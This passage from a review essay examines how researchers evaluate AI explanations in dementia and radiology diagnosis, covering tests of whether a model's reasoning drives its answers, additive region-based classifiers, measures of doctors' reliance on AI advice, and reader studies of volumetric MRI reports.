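Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran this test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, with about 500 questions each, nearly all yes-or-no. Another language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "enlarged" to "normal", so that the reasoning implied a different answer. As a control, it also reworded the reasoning without changing any facts, and this changed at most about 3% of the answers.

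The result depended on how the researchers presented the changed reasoning, especially for LLaVA-Med. When they labelled it as evidence in a new prompt, LLaVA-Med gave the answer it implied in 33% of cases. When they inserted it as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med did so in 74%. For MedGemma, the figures were 56% and 62%. A developer who tried only one method could therefore conclude either that LLaVA-Med's reasoning usually determines its answers or that it usually does not.

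Changing the side of the atrophy influenced the answer less than changing any other clinical detail. Even with the more effective method, the answer followed the change in only 17% of 29 cases for LLaVA-Med and 47% of 38 cases for MedGemma, though these samples are small. A report could therefore give a side that had little to do with the diagnosis, even though neurologists use the side to help distinguish the forms of frontotemporal dementia.

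Passing this test shows only that the written reasons can influence the answer, not that they describe the image correctly. The changed details were often false, and even with the less effective method, following them led LLaVA-Med to change 32% of its originally correct answers and MedGemma to change 46%.

### Making the explanation part of the calculation

Some researchers avoid the problem of describing a black box by building a classifier from parts that people can read. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *RegionFM*, did this for dementia. Their system makes a separate image for each of up to 15 groups of brain regions, such as the frontal lobes or the ventricles. Each image keeps the original voxels of one group and fills the rest of the brain with a uniform grey. A large network that other researchers had already trained on brain scans converts each image into a list of numbers, z. The classifier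 multiplies these by learned weights, w, to get the group's contribution, and then adds up the contributions:

s(k) = w(k) · z(k)

h = b₀ + Σₖ a(k) × s(k)

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ)

Here b₀ is a constant, and a(k) is 1 if the scan has usable data for group k and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lateral temporal group contributes 0.9, the ventricles 0.5 and the frontal lobes 0.2, the other groups together contribute −0.4, and b₀ is −0.2. Then h is 1.0 and the probability of disease is 73%. Without the lateral temporal contribution, h would be 0.1 and the probability 52%. A sentence generated from a template could report that difference, and it would be true of the classifier by construction.

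The values in a relevance map also add up to the output score, but only because the method divides up that score after the classifier has computed it. Another choice of α and β would divide it differently. In RegionFM, the classifier computes its result by adding up the values.

This approach reduces accuracy. The table shows the AUC for Neuro-JEPA, the most successful of the three pretrained networks. The OASIS-1 dataset has 226 people, some with cognitive impairment, and NACC has 1,104 people, half of them with Alzheimer's dementia.

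| Classifier | OASIS-1 | NACC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scan, network retrained for the task | 0.760 | 0.938 |
| Whole scan, network unchanged | 0.683 | 0.925 |
| Groups of regions, added up | 0.730 | 0.848 |
| Single regions, added up | 0.556 | 0.659 |

On OASIS-1, the loss of 0.03 is small compared with the variation between repeated runs, but the loss on NACC is substantial. Given one random patient and one random healthy person, the best whole-scan classifier ranks them in the wrong order about 6% of the time, and the additive one about 15%. Most of this loss comes from dividing up the brain, since leaving the network unchanged accounts for only 0.013. Dividing the brain more finely would let the text name single structures, which neurologists might prefer, but it makes the classifier much worse.

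Even an exact contribution of 0.9 doesn't show whether the network responded to shrinkage, the brightness of the tissue or an effect of the scanner. Zhang and Tang also centre the contributions on an unusual reference point, the average of the training data. About half the people in NACC have dementia, so a contribution of 0 means that the region looks like the average of a mixed group, not that it looks healthy.

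The group names may also be misleading. Each image keeps the outline of the whole brain, because the grey filling stops at the brain's edge. Tinauer and colleagues found that Alzheimer's classifiers can rely heavily on this outline. If the pretrained network does too, the outline's effect will be spread across all the groups, and a contribution labelled "frontal" may come partly from the shape of the whole brain.

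The published results make this worth investigating. Zhang and Tang list the five groups whose contributions differed most between patients and healthy people in each dataset. Neither list includes the medial temporal lobe, where typical Alzheimer's disease starts, and one includes the cerebellum, at the back of the head. Under the usual check against known anatomy, this mismatch would count against the explanation. But the contributions here are exact, so the mismatch comes from the classifier, and a neurologist who read about it would have good reason to be cautious.

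To test how much the outline matters, the researchers could fill the target region with grey as well, leaving only the outline and the shade of grey, and measure how well the classifier still worked. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing built-in interpretability as strictly as any other explanation. Their advice applies here because the formula guarantees the numbers but not the names attached to them.

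## How studies measure understanding and appropriate trust

A written explanation can describe a classifier accurately without helping a doctor, so researchers also have to test explanations on readers. They can ask doctors for their opinions, ask them to predict what the classifier will do, or record their diagnoses with and without the explanation. Opinions are the easiest to collect, but only diagnoses show whether doctors can tell the classifier's right outputs from its wrong ones.

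### Interviews and ratings

Singh and colleagues interviewed four radiologists and two memory clinic neurologists in February and March 2025. They met one or two doctors at a time, presented an example case, and went through each type of explanation for an hour or more. Besides the template text, the doctors saw a group-level explanation, which sorts patients into those likely to stay stable and those likely to decline, and plots of how ten similar patients fared over six years.

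The radiologists preferred text to relevance maps and thought that having regions picked out in advance could save time. They also asked for explanations that follow diagnostic guidelines and highlight the regions relevant to the suspected disease. However, a text limited to those regions could leave out evidence for a different disease.

The neurologists, who wanted only a few key facts, liked the group-level explanation for discussions with colleagues. They thought the plots of similar patients might encourage people to exercise or stop smoking, but could also cause needless anxiety. They expected each explanation to include its degree of certainty, which the template omits. Both professions wanted the system to account for earlier scans and other conditions, such as depression.

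Interviews are a good way to find out what doctors need, but these doctors did not diagnose patients with and without the explanations. Their approval therefore only weakly supports the researchers' view that the explanations could make diagnosis more efficient. Singh and colleagues also warn that they did not randomly choose the two neurologists, who may already have favoured such systems.

Reporting opinions as numbers can make weak evidence look strong. The developers of another Alzheimer's system, which combines text with relevance maps and scores for clinical features, surveyed five doctors and reported a trust score of 100%. Only one doctor expressed full trust. The other four understood the diagnosis but wanted further clarification, which the developers also counted as trust. Even if only 55% of such specialists would give one of those two answers, all five in a random sample would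 do so about one time in 20.

Trust is an attitude, while relying on advice is a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, warns against using one to measure the other. A doctor may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show that people had followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice.

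Ratings contain some information about quality. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, had 37 physicians evaluate analyses of nine clinical cases. The physicians rated language models more highly when the models had higher scores on medical benchmarks, but each further gain in benchmark score raised the ratings by less. Ratings may therefore distinguish a poor model from a good one better than they distinguish two good ones. They also concern a model's general ability, while a doctor with a patient needs to know whether a particular output is wrong. Preference rankings, which Kayser and colleagues collected in their chest X-ray experiment, have the same limitation.

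### Predicting the classifier

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its outputs. Researchers call this simulatability, and *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two tests of it. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output after a particular change to the input.

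Counterfactual simulation would show that the explanation for the invented 72-year-old is misleading. The explanation cites her small hippocampus, but the classifier responds to a bright band in the scan. Researchers could ask a neurologist what the classifier would output if her hippocampus were a normal size. A neurologist who believed the explanation would predict "cognitively normal" and be wrong.

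Explanations have had mixed success in these tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that LIME, a method that scores how much each input feature contributes to an output, helped people predict the outputs of a tabular data classifier in both tests. For a text classifier, none of the five methods in the same experiment clearly helped with forward simulation, according to the summary in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021). In that test, people saw explanations only for practice examples. Explanations of the test examples could have given away the answers.

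Doctors can also do well on a prediction test without understanding the classifier. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a doctor who ignores the explanation and predicts the correct diagnosis every time will match 90% of its outputs. Researchers therefore need to include many cases in the test that the classifier gets wrong.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar problem when language models replaced human readers. The models had to predict the outputs of text classifiers that were wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the text's true category would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they were given only the task and the category names, and explanations usually added little. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" to make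 the models use the explanations, the best "explanation" was one that just revealed which category each label stood for.

The same weakness affects a test of written explanations for chest X-rays. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) used a vision-language model in place of a human reader to infer the classifier's predictions. In the version that explains an already trained classifier, the model succeeded 82% of the time with the image alone, 89% with the image and text, and 90% with the text alone. The text probably did so well because such explanations often name the finding they explain. This shows that the text matches the prediction, but not that it would help a doctor understand the classifier.

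A clinician who can predict a classifier's output may still not recognise when it is wrong. For example, a neurologist might correctly predict that a classifier will output "Alzheimer's disease" for a patient with frontotemporal dementia, and then agree with that diagnosis.

### Decisions before and after advice

The most direct test is to record what doctors decide. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The first answer lets researchers calculate two rates:

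relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers corrected after right advice / all initially wrong answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = initially right answers kept after wrong advice / all initially right answers followed by wrong advice

Reliance is appropriate when relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both high. A doctor who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a doctor who always ignores it scores the reverse.

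In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources. The table is calculated from the counts they report for the 736 decisions.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Rate |
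|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | Relative AI reliance: 64.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | Relative self-reliance: 64.6% |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | |

The physicians followed the advice selectively. They adopted it in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, but they also gave up 17 correct answers, or 35% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

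The measured rate of overreliance depends heavily on how it is defined. Some studies count every wrong final answer after wrong advice, which in this experiment would be 61 of 92 decisions, or 66%. But in 44 of those decisions the physician had been wrong from the start, so the advice may have changed nothing. The narrower rate of 35% better measures the harm done by the advice, although it misses physicians whom the advice made more confident in a mistake.

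Researchers need to report both how often people accept right advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because an explanation can raise one rate and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more right advice when explanations included examples than when explanations only scored features. But people who saw examples resisted less wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite trade-off. Among 126 people who classified images, explanations shown with confidence scores increased self-reliance and reduced reliance on the AI system. With such a trade-off, people may have become more or less willing to accept advice without becoming better at judging it.

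### How an average hides harm

Suppose doctors diagnose 100 patients with a classifier that is right about 70 of them. Adding a written explanation raises the doctors' accuracy by 6 percentage points for those 70 patients and lowers it by 10 points for the other 30. The overall change is:

0.70 × 6 − 0.30 × 10 = 4.2 − 3.0 = +1.2 points

If a study reported only this average, readers would conclude that the explanation helped slightly, although it made the doctors considerably worse at catching errors. The average also depends on how often the classifier is right. If the doctors behaved the same way, they would gain 4.4 points with a classifier that was right 90% of the time and lose 0.4 points with one that was right 60% of the time.

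In the study by Chanda and colleagues, overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. Accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the advice was right, but fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong. Average accuracy rose mainly because only one piece of advice in eight was wrong.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people don't get better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations, once for a single combined recommendation and once for advice split by type of data. Explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 points for the combined recommendation and 3.8 points for the split advice. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against reading the higher score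 as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The two separate rates are also averages. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians received wrong advice after a right first answer in 48 cases. They kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the advice, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The overall rate of 65% describes neither group well, although the numbers are small and the researchers did not control which sources looked supportive.

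### Isolating the effect of the text

Hou and colleagues compared doctors only with and without their complete diagnostic system, AD-CARE, so they could not tell whether the written reasons helped. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers need four groups, each shown one more thing than the last.

| What the doctor sees | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| The scan and the patient's clinical information | |
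| The same, plus the classifier's prediction | The effect of the prediction |
| The same, plus the regional measurements | The effect of the measurements |
| The same, plus the written explanation | The effect of the text |

When doctors already have the numbers, a written explanation made from a template adds little except the choice of regions and the wording. One written by a language model also adds medical background. In either case, researchers should compare the groups separately for right and wrong predictions, to tell whether the explanation improves doctors' judgement or merely persuades them to agree with the classifier.

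Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without its sources, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which component improved accuracy. They also had no group that looked at each question twice without advice. Some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look, so an experiment with two-stage answers should give the unaided group a second look too.

Doctors may remember a scan they have already seen with a different kind of help. Researchers can avoid this by showing each doctor different scans in each condition and rotating the scans between doctors, so that every scan appears in every condition.

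Studies can also vary the quality of the explanation. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing both right and wrong advice with supporting evidence, evidence that is merely on the same topic, contradicting evidence, and no evidence. In a dementia study, the on-topic text might mention a small hippocampus, which fits several diseases. If neurologists found this as convincing as a description of the whole pattern of atrophy, they would be responding more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

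### From the experiment to the clinic

Good classifiers make few errors, so a realistic sample of cases provides little information about how doctors handle those errors. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, or 6.5%, counted towards relative self-reliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation had lowered relative self-reliance from 65% to 55%, researchers would need about 370 such decisions per group, by a standard calculation. Each group would then have to make roughly 5,700 decisions in total, which would require more than 350 physicians answering 16 questions each.

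Many researchers therefore include more wrong cases than a clinic would see. If half of the advice were wrong and physicians were initially right on about half of those cases, 1,400 to 1,500 decisions per group would be enough. But participants may notice the errors and become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, where a long run of right outputs can make people careless. The average effect would also be misleading, because the explanation that gained 1.2 points in the earlier example would lose 2 with half the predictions wrong. Researchers can recalculate the average for a realistic error rate, but they can't correct for the suspicion in the same way.

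Short written cases, or vignettes, also differ from clinical practice. Chanda and colleagues had physicians choose from a list of answers and told them not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other AI tools. A neurologist in a memory clinic can examine the patient again, speak to a relative or order an amyloid scan, any of which might reveal an error that a physician working from a vignette could not discover.

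In an experiment, no patient suffers if a participant is wrong, which also affects how much effort people make. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when a right answer matters more to them. Doctors might therefore check an explanation more carefully in a clinic than in an experiment. But they also have less time in a clinic, so it is hard to predict whether an experiment will overstate or understate the harm.

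In the review of general research on reliance, 20 of the 22 experiments mainly used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI systems. Such studies can show how people respond to confident advice, but a lay person can't tell from a scan whether the hippocampus is a normal size. Only studies of doctors can test whether written explanations help by giving readers reasons they can check, as supporters hope.

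### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI system's own task. They raise four objections to this focus.

- Doctors do not simply accept or reject advice. They may follow part of it, or get an idea from it.
- Experiments often give the AI system an unrealistic role. Advice that appears before a decision in a study might appear in a hospital after the doctor has already placed an order.
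- The system's task is usually only part of the doctor's. Wrong advice might still prompt a test or an early follow-up that benefits the patient.
- A system can be valuable in ways that have nothing to do with the decision, for example by helping a doctor explain a diagnosis to a patient or colleague.

The third objection matters most for dementia. Suppose a classifier wrongly outputs "Alzheimer's disease" for a patient with frontotemporal dementia. The neurologist, who had suspected frontotemporal dementia, is now unsure and orders an amyloid scan. The scan is negative, and the neurologist returns to the original diagnosis. An experiment that ended when the neurologist changed their mind would record overreliance, although the patient got the right diagnosis. The fourth objection fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the neurologists valued some explanations mainly as an aid to communication.

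Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic experiments, for example ones in which radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting a suggested one.

The best reason to keep measuring reliance, given by Chanda and colleagues, is that a system can raise average accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to catch. Researchers will notice this only if they report separately on the cases where the system is wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

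These positions are compatible, because the critique is mostly about which actions to record, while the reply is about how to divide up the results. Researchers could let neurologists order tests, state their confidence and list several possible diagnoses, and still analyse the classifier's right and wrong outputs separately. If neurologists who read the text ordered fewer amyloid scans when the classifier was right, the text might be saving patients an unnecessary test. If they also ordered fewer when it was wrong, the text would be reducing their chances of catching the error.

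## Whether regional measurements help readers without any explanation

Companies already sell software that measures a patient's brain regions and reports the results to radiologists, without a classifier or any sentences explaining a prediction. These volumetric reports contain the same kind of numbers as the written explanations of Singh and colleagues, so they can show whether the numbers help on their own. If doctors diagnose better with such a report, any benefit found in an experiment on written explanations could come from the measurements rather than the text.

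### What a volumetric report shows

A volumetric report compares the volume of each brain region with the volumes found in healthy people of the same age and sex, usually after adjusting for head size, and gives the result as a percentile. A hippocampus at the 5th percentile is smaller than that of about 95% of comparable healthy people. The percentile is another form of the w-score. If healthy people's volumes follow a normal distribution, a w-score of −1 is the 16th percentile and −2 is the 2nd. The invented patient's left middle temporal gyrus, with a w-score of −2.67, would be at the 0.4th percentile.

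The products present these numbers differently. A program called mdbrain lists 18 regions in a table and marks values more than two standard deviations from the average of 3,179 healthy people. A report developed at University College London shows grey matter volumes in a circular chart, coloured from green for high percentiles to red for low ones. Its logarithmic scale spreads out the lowest percentiles, where mild and severe atrophy would otherwise be hard to tell apart. Another program, BIOMETRICA, colours the places on the brain where a patient has less grey matter than expected. One hospital's version used data from only 26 healthy people to set the expected amount.

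Regulators in Europe or the United States had approved 17 such products by early 2021, according to *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools for dementia* (Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues, 2021). Only four of the companies had published tests of their reports in people with dementia.

### Nine readers in random order

Most early studies of volumetric reports had two or three readers. Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues (2021), in *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia*, recruited nine readers to test the London report: three consultant neuroradiologists, three registrars (doctors training in neuroradiology) and three non-clinical image analysts. All nine read scans from 16 people with Alzheimer's disease, 14 with frontotemporal dementia and 15 controls. The controls had come to the clinic worried about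 their memory, but their examinations and tests were normal.

Each reader saw every scan twice, once with the report and once without, in an order randomised separately for each reader. Besides these, they knew only the person's age and sex. They first decided whether the brain had lost more volume than normal for the person's age and, if so, chose between the two diseases. The table gives the results for the first decision, with those without the report listed first.

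| Readers | Patients rated abnormal | Controls rated normal | All scans rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 68.9% → 80.0% | 75.6% → 80.0% | 71.1% → 80.0% |
| Registrars | 75.5% → 81.1% | 82.2% → 68.8% | 77.7% → 77.0% |
| Image analysts | 70.0% → 85.5% | 77.7% → 68.9% | 72.6% → 80.0% |
| All nine | 71.5% → 82.2% | 78.5% → 72.3% | 73.8% → 79.0% |

Across all nine readers, only the improvement in recognising patients was statistically significant. The readers correctly rated patients' scans as abnormal in 29 more of 270 readings, and wrongly rated controls' scans as abnormal in about 8 more of 135 readings.

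Pemberton and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that the report helped consultants most and that readers need experience to benefit fully from it. The consultants' overall gain was statistically significant and the image analysts' was not, but the two gains were almost the same size (8.9 and 7.4 percentage points). The researchers acknowledge that the results differed in significance because the consultants varied less. Consultants also had the lowest accuracy of the three groups without the report, so they had the most room to improve. Each group had only three people, so one unusual reader could change the result.

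The report helped readers less in telling the diseases apart. With percentiles for every lobe, they correctly identified Alzheimer's disease in 65% of the patients who had it, up from 58%, and frontotemporal dementia in 44%, up from 39%. Neither change was significant. The patients with frontotemporal dementia were about 60 years old on average and had been ill for only three and a half years, so their atrophy may still have been slight.

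The most worrying result is that readers who wrongly rated a control's scan as abnormal were significantly more confident when they had the report. The researchers suggest that these readers may have misjudged the scan by eye and then used the report to support their judgment. Almost every brain has some region with a fairly low percentile, so a reader who already suspects atrophy can usually find a number that seems to support the suspicion.

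### A larger gain in a fixed order

*Artificial intelligence–based rapid brain volumetry substantially improves differential diagnosis in dementia* (Rudolph, Rueckel and colleagues, 2024), a German study of mdbrain, reported a much larger improvement. Seven readers assessed scans from 17 people with Alzheimer's disease, 18 with frontotemporal dementia and 20 healthy controls. The readers were two neuroradiologists with ten years' experience of diagnosing dementia from images, two general radiologists with five and seven years, and three residents with a year or less. For each scan, readers divided five points among the three possible diagnoses, which let them express doubt.

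The researchers pooled the points within each group of readers and calculated the AUC, which is higher when the points better separate people with a disease from everyone else.

| Readers | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists | 0.838 → 0.884 | 0.858 → 0.842 |
| General radiologists | 0.794 → 0.902 | 0.798 → 0.874 |
| Residents | 0.692 → 0.889 | 0.841 → 0.863 |
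| All seven | 0.800 → 0.926 | 0.871 → 0.885 |

For Alzheimer's disease, the gains were significant for the general radiologists, the residents and the whole group. With the report, the residents did about as well as the neuroradiologists. None of the gains for frontotemporal dementia were significant. Pooling somewhat overstates the readers' performance, because individual mistakes partly cancel out, and a patient's scan usually has one reader rather than seven. Still, the individual readers' average AUC for Alzheimer's disease rose from 0.72 to 0.84, a large improvement.

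Every reader assessed all the scans first without the report and then with it 30 to 60 days later, so any improvement from practice, a second look or cases seen in the meantime counts as a benefit of the report. The wait makes readers less likely to remember a scan, but it also gives an inexperienced resident another month or two of training. The two least experienced residents improved most, which fits both a helpful report and ordinary learning. Practice alone does not readily explain why the group improved so much on Alzheimer's disease and so little on frontotemporal dementia, although readers had less room to improve on the second.

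A random order, as in the London study, spreads readers' learning evenly over readings with and without the report, so that it isn't mistaken for an effect of the report. Rudolph and colleagues had no group that read the scans twice without the report, and they list a possible training effect among their study's limitations. Three of the co-authors worked for the company that makes mdbrain.

### Patients from memory clinics

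The choice of patients may matter as much as the order of reading. Rudolph and colleagues started with 161 people from research cohorts, and a radiology resident selected 55 whose scans had no movement artefacts, no old strokes and at most mild white matter damage. The healthy controls had near-perfect memory scores. Many patients in a memory clinic have the features that this selection removed. Some have mild impairment, two diseases at once, or a condition such as depression that affects memory without shrinking the brain in a typical way. A report that helps readers separate clear cases may be of little help with these patients.

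*Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Persson, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues, 2025) studied 366 patients from a memory clinic in Oslo. Dementia was present in 201, mild cognitive impairment in 86, and subjective cognitive decline in 79, meaning they felt their memory was getting worse but had no measurable impairment. Two experienced neuroradiologists graded atrophy of the inner temporal lobe on the usual scale from 0 to 4. For some patients, they also had the percentile of hippocampal volume from NeuroQuant, a commercial program.

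Neither neuroradiologist saw any patient twice. The first graded 190 patients without the percentile and then 176 with it, while the second graded the same 190 with it and then the same 176 without it. Every patient therefore had one grade of each kind, and neither memory nor practice favoured one condition overall. However, the second neuroradiologist may have learned to grade scans better by seeing 190 of them next to their percentiles before grading any without, which could have made the comparison less clear.

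| Comparison | Grade by eye | Grade with percentile | Percentile alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia or subjective decline | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Alzheimer's disease or another cause | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The percentile did not significantly improve the neuroradiologists' ability to separate dementia from subjective decline overall. It did among patients over 65, where the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.79, but the AUC fell slightly among younger patients. Such subgroup results are often due to chance.

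The last column shows that the percentile alone was significantly better than the neuroradiologists, even when they could see the percentile. They must often have seen a useful number and not changed their grade enough in response. Persson and colleagues suggest that the neuroradiologists trusted their own long experience more than an unfamiliar program. The task may also have discouraged them from using the percentile. They had to grade what they saw on a five-step scale, which covers more than the hippocampus, not say whether the patient had dementia. A neuroradiologist who believed the percentile could still have thought it wrong to change a visual grade because of it.

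The researchers go further and conclude that a neuroradiologist's assessment of this region adds nothing when a measurement is available. Their results support this only for the narrow task they studied. An earlier study from the same clinic, *Regional MRI volumetry using NeuroQuant versus visual rating scales*, also found that hippocampal volume was better than the visual grade for recognising dementia (AUC 0.80 versus 0.69). But the two methods did about equally well in the other regions it examined, and radiologists normally consider the whole brain.

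Persson and colleagues' data also show why clinic patients are hard to sort. The hippocampus's percentile averaged 62 in subjective decline, 40 in mild impairment and 20 in dementia, but the standard deviation within each group was between 25 and 30, so the groups overlapped heavily. The averages were closer for Alzheimer's disease (20) and other causes (29). This sample was still easier to sort than a real clinic's patients, because the researchers left out patients with mixed or unspecific causes and, in the main comparison, people with mild impairment, who fall between the other two groups.

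Hedderich, Schmitz-Koep and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of normative brain volume reports on the diagnosis of neurodegenerative dementia*, came closer to everyday practice by studying 112 consecutive patients with suspected dementia who were referred to a Munich hospital over a year. Two neuroradiology residents read each MRI scan with and without a BIOMETRICA map, in random order and four weeks apart. The reference was a PET scan of the brain's sugar use, which falls in areas affected by these diseases. With the map, one resident's accuracy at recognising a neurodegenerative disease rose from 69% to 71% and the other's from 66% to 69%, but neither change was significant. The second resident did become significantly more confident.

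Hedderich and colleagues had found a clear benefit in an earlier study of preselected patients. They had expected a smaller effect in unselected patients, though they note that the two studies also had different readers. Using PET as the reference also limits how much any MRI report could help, because the brain's sugar use usually falls before its tissue shrinks. Some patients with an abnormal PET scan may therefore have had no atrophy to measure.

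### Sharper judgement or a different threshold

A report can change a reader's answers in two ways. It can help them tell diseased brains from healthy ones, or it can make them readier, or less ready, to call any brain abnormal. The second kind of change raises accuracy in one group of people and lowers it in the other. A simple index separates the two:

index = share of patients recognised + share of people without disease recognised − 1

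A reader who guesses has an index of 0, however often they guess "abnormal", and a perfect reader has an index of 1. The table gives the index for the studies that published the necessary figures. It includes one more study, *Automated Volumetric Software in Dementia* by Tanabe, Lim and colleagues, in which four neuroradiologists read scans from 39 patients and 21 healthy people.

| Readers | Patients recognised | People without disease recognised | Index |
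|---|---|---|---|
| Pemberton and colleagues, all nine | 71.5% → 82.2% | 78.5% → 72.3% | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hedderich and colleagues, first resident | 75% → 58% | 62% → 85% | 0.37 → 0.43 |
| Hedderich and colleagues, second resident | 51% → 56% | 82% → 82% | 0.33 → 0.38 |
| Tanabe and colleagues, all four | 51% → 62% | 89% → 75% | 0.40 → 0.37 |

The index never changed by more than about 0.06, and it fell once, while the shares changed by up to 23 percentage points. In these studies, the reports mostly changed how willing readers were to say disease was present and only slightly improved their ability to detect it.

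The direction of the change also varied. The neuroradiologists in Tanabe and colleagues' study became more inclined to diagnose disease, and the researchers suspect that the report biased them towards diagnosing it in healthy people. The first resident in Munich became less inclined to do so. With the map, he or she wrongly suspected disease in 8 people instead of 21, but missed it in 24 instead of 14. The map coloured only areas of at least 1 ml that passed a statistical test, so it could have been nearly blank for a patient with mild, scattered atrophy, and this may have reassured the reader.

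Whether such a shift helps depends on what share of the people scanned have one of the diseases. In the London study, two thirds had dementia. If its results held elsewhere, the report would raise overall accuracy only where that share was above about a third. Below that, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra correct diagnoses. This estimate is rough, since the rise in false alarms could be due to chance, but it shows why a gain in a study where most people had dementia may not carry over to a clinic that sees many worried healthy people.

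The experienced readers in Rudolph and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern for frontotemporal dementia. With the report, the two neuroradiologists gave this diagnosis an average of 56 points out of 90 in patients who had it, up from 46. The researchers accurately describe this as a gain in confidence, but the average also rose from 16 to 22 in people who did not have the disease, and the readers' AUC did not improve.

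### Routine use

According to the review by Pemberton and colleagues, a survey published in 2019 found that only 5.7% of 193 European centres regularly used volumetric reports, while 81.3% routinely graded the inner temporal lobe by eye. The centres mentioned limited availability, lack of time and difficulty interpreting the results.

Canada's consensus conference on dementia advises against routine use of automated measurement until larger studies show that it improves diagnosis (*CCCDTD5 Clinical role of neuroimaging and liquid biomarkers*, 2021). Buchert notes that under the German guideline, an experienced reader should also assess the images. Persson and colleagues, by contrast, recommend wider use, especially in hospitals where radiologists have little practice with visual grading.

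The newer studies do not settle the disagreement. Persson and colleagues' study is much larger than the earlier ones, but it covers one region and two readers. None of these studies randomly assigned patients to have their scans read with or without a report and then tracked their outcomes, so none shows whether a report leads to earlier treatment, fewer unnecessary tests or fewer wrong diagnoses.

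### Sentences built on the same numbers

Measurements alone can produce gains as large as those credited to complete AI systems. The consultants in London gained 9 percentage points from a page of percentiles. The doctors in Hou and colleagues' study gained 6 to 11 points from AD-CARE, which gave them measurements, a diagnosis and written reasons. The cases and tasks differed too much to compare these gains directly, but the measurements may explain part of AD-CARE's benefit.

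The gains from a volumetric report may also not extend to a text, because the text usually contains less information. A volumetric report shows every region it measures, including the normal ones. A neurologist who sees a hippocampus at the 60th percentile next to an output of "Alzheimer's disease" has a reason to question the output. The text from Singh and colleagues' template would leave out that hippocampus.

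Both forms depend on accurate measurements, but these studies hardly tested what happens when the measurements are wrong. Rudolph and colleagues included only scans that passed the program's quality check, and Hedderich and colleagues checked every segmentation by eye, so readers may have seen few faulty numbers. Such numbers could be harder to question in a fluent sentence than in a table shown beside the outline of the region. Researchers could test this by moving the boundary of a region in some scans and comparing how often doctors notice the error with each form.

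Persuasive wording could look beneficial in one of these studies and harmful in another. The neuroradiologists in Oslo would have been more accurate if persuasive text had led them to follow the percentile more closely. In Tanabe and colleagues' study, readers already misdiagnosed healthy people more often with the report than without it, and the same text would have increased those errors.

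## What written explanations do when the advice is right and when it is wrong

Studies of volumetric reports can't show what a written explanation adds. Kayser and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in October 2024. They gave 85 doctors and medical students the same classifier's advice on chest X-rays, with and without a written explanation, and analysed right and wrong advice separately.

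### One classifier presented as four

Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the advice alone, with a relevance map, with a written explanation, and with both. Every case included background on the patient and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia. Participants judged the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present", and rated how much the explanation had helped them decide whether the advice was right.

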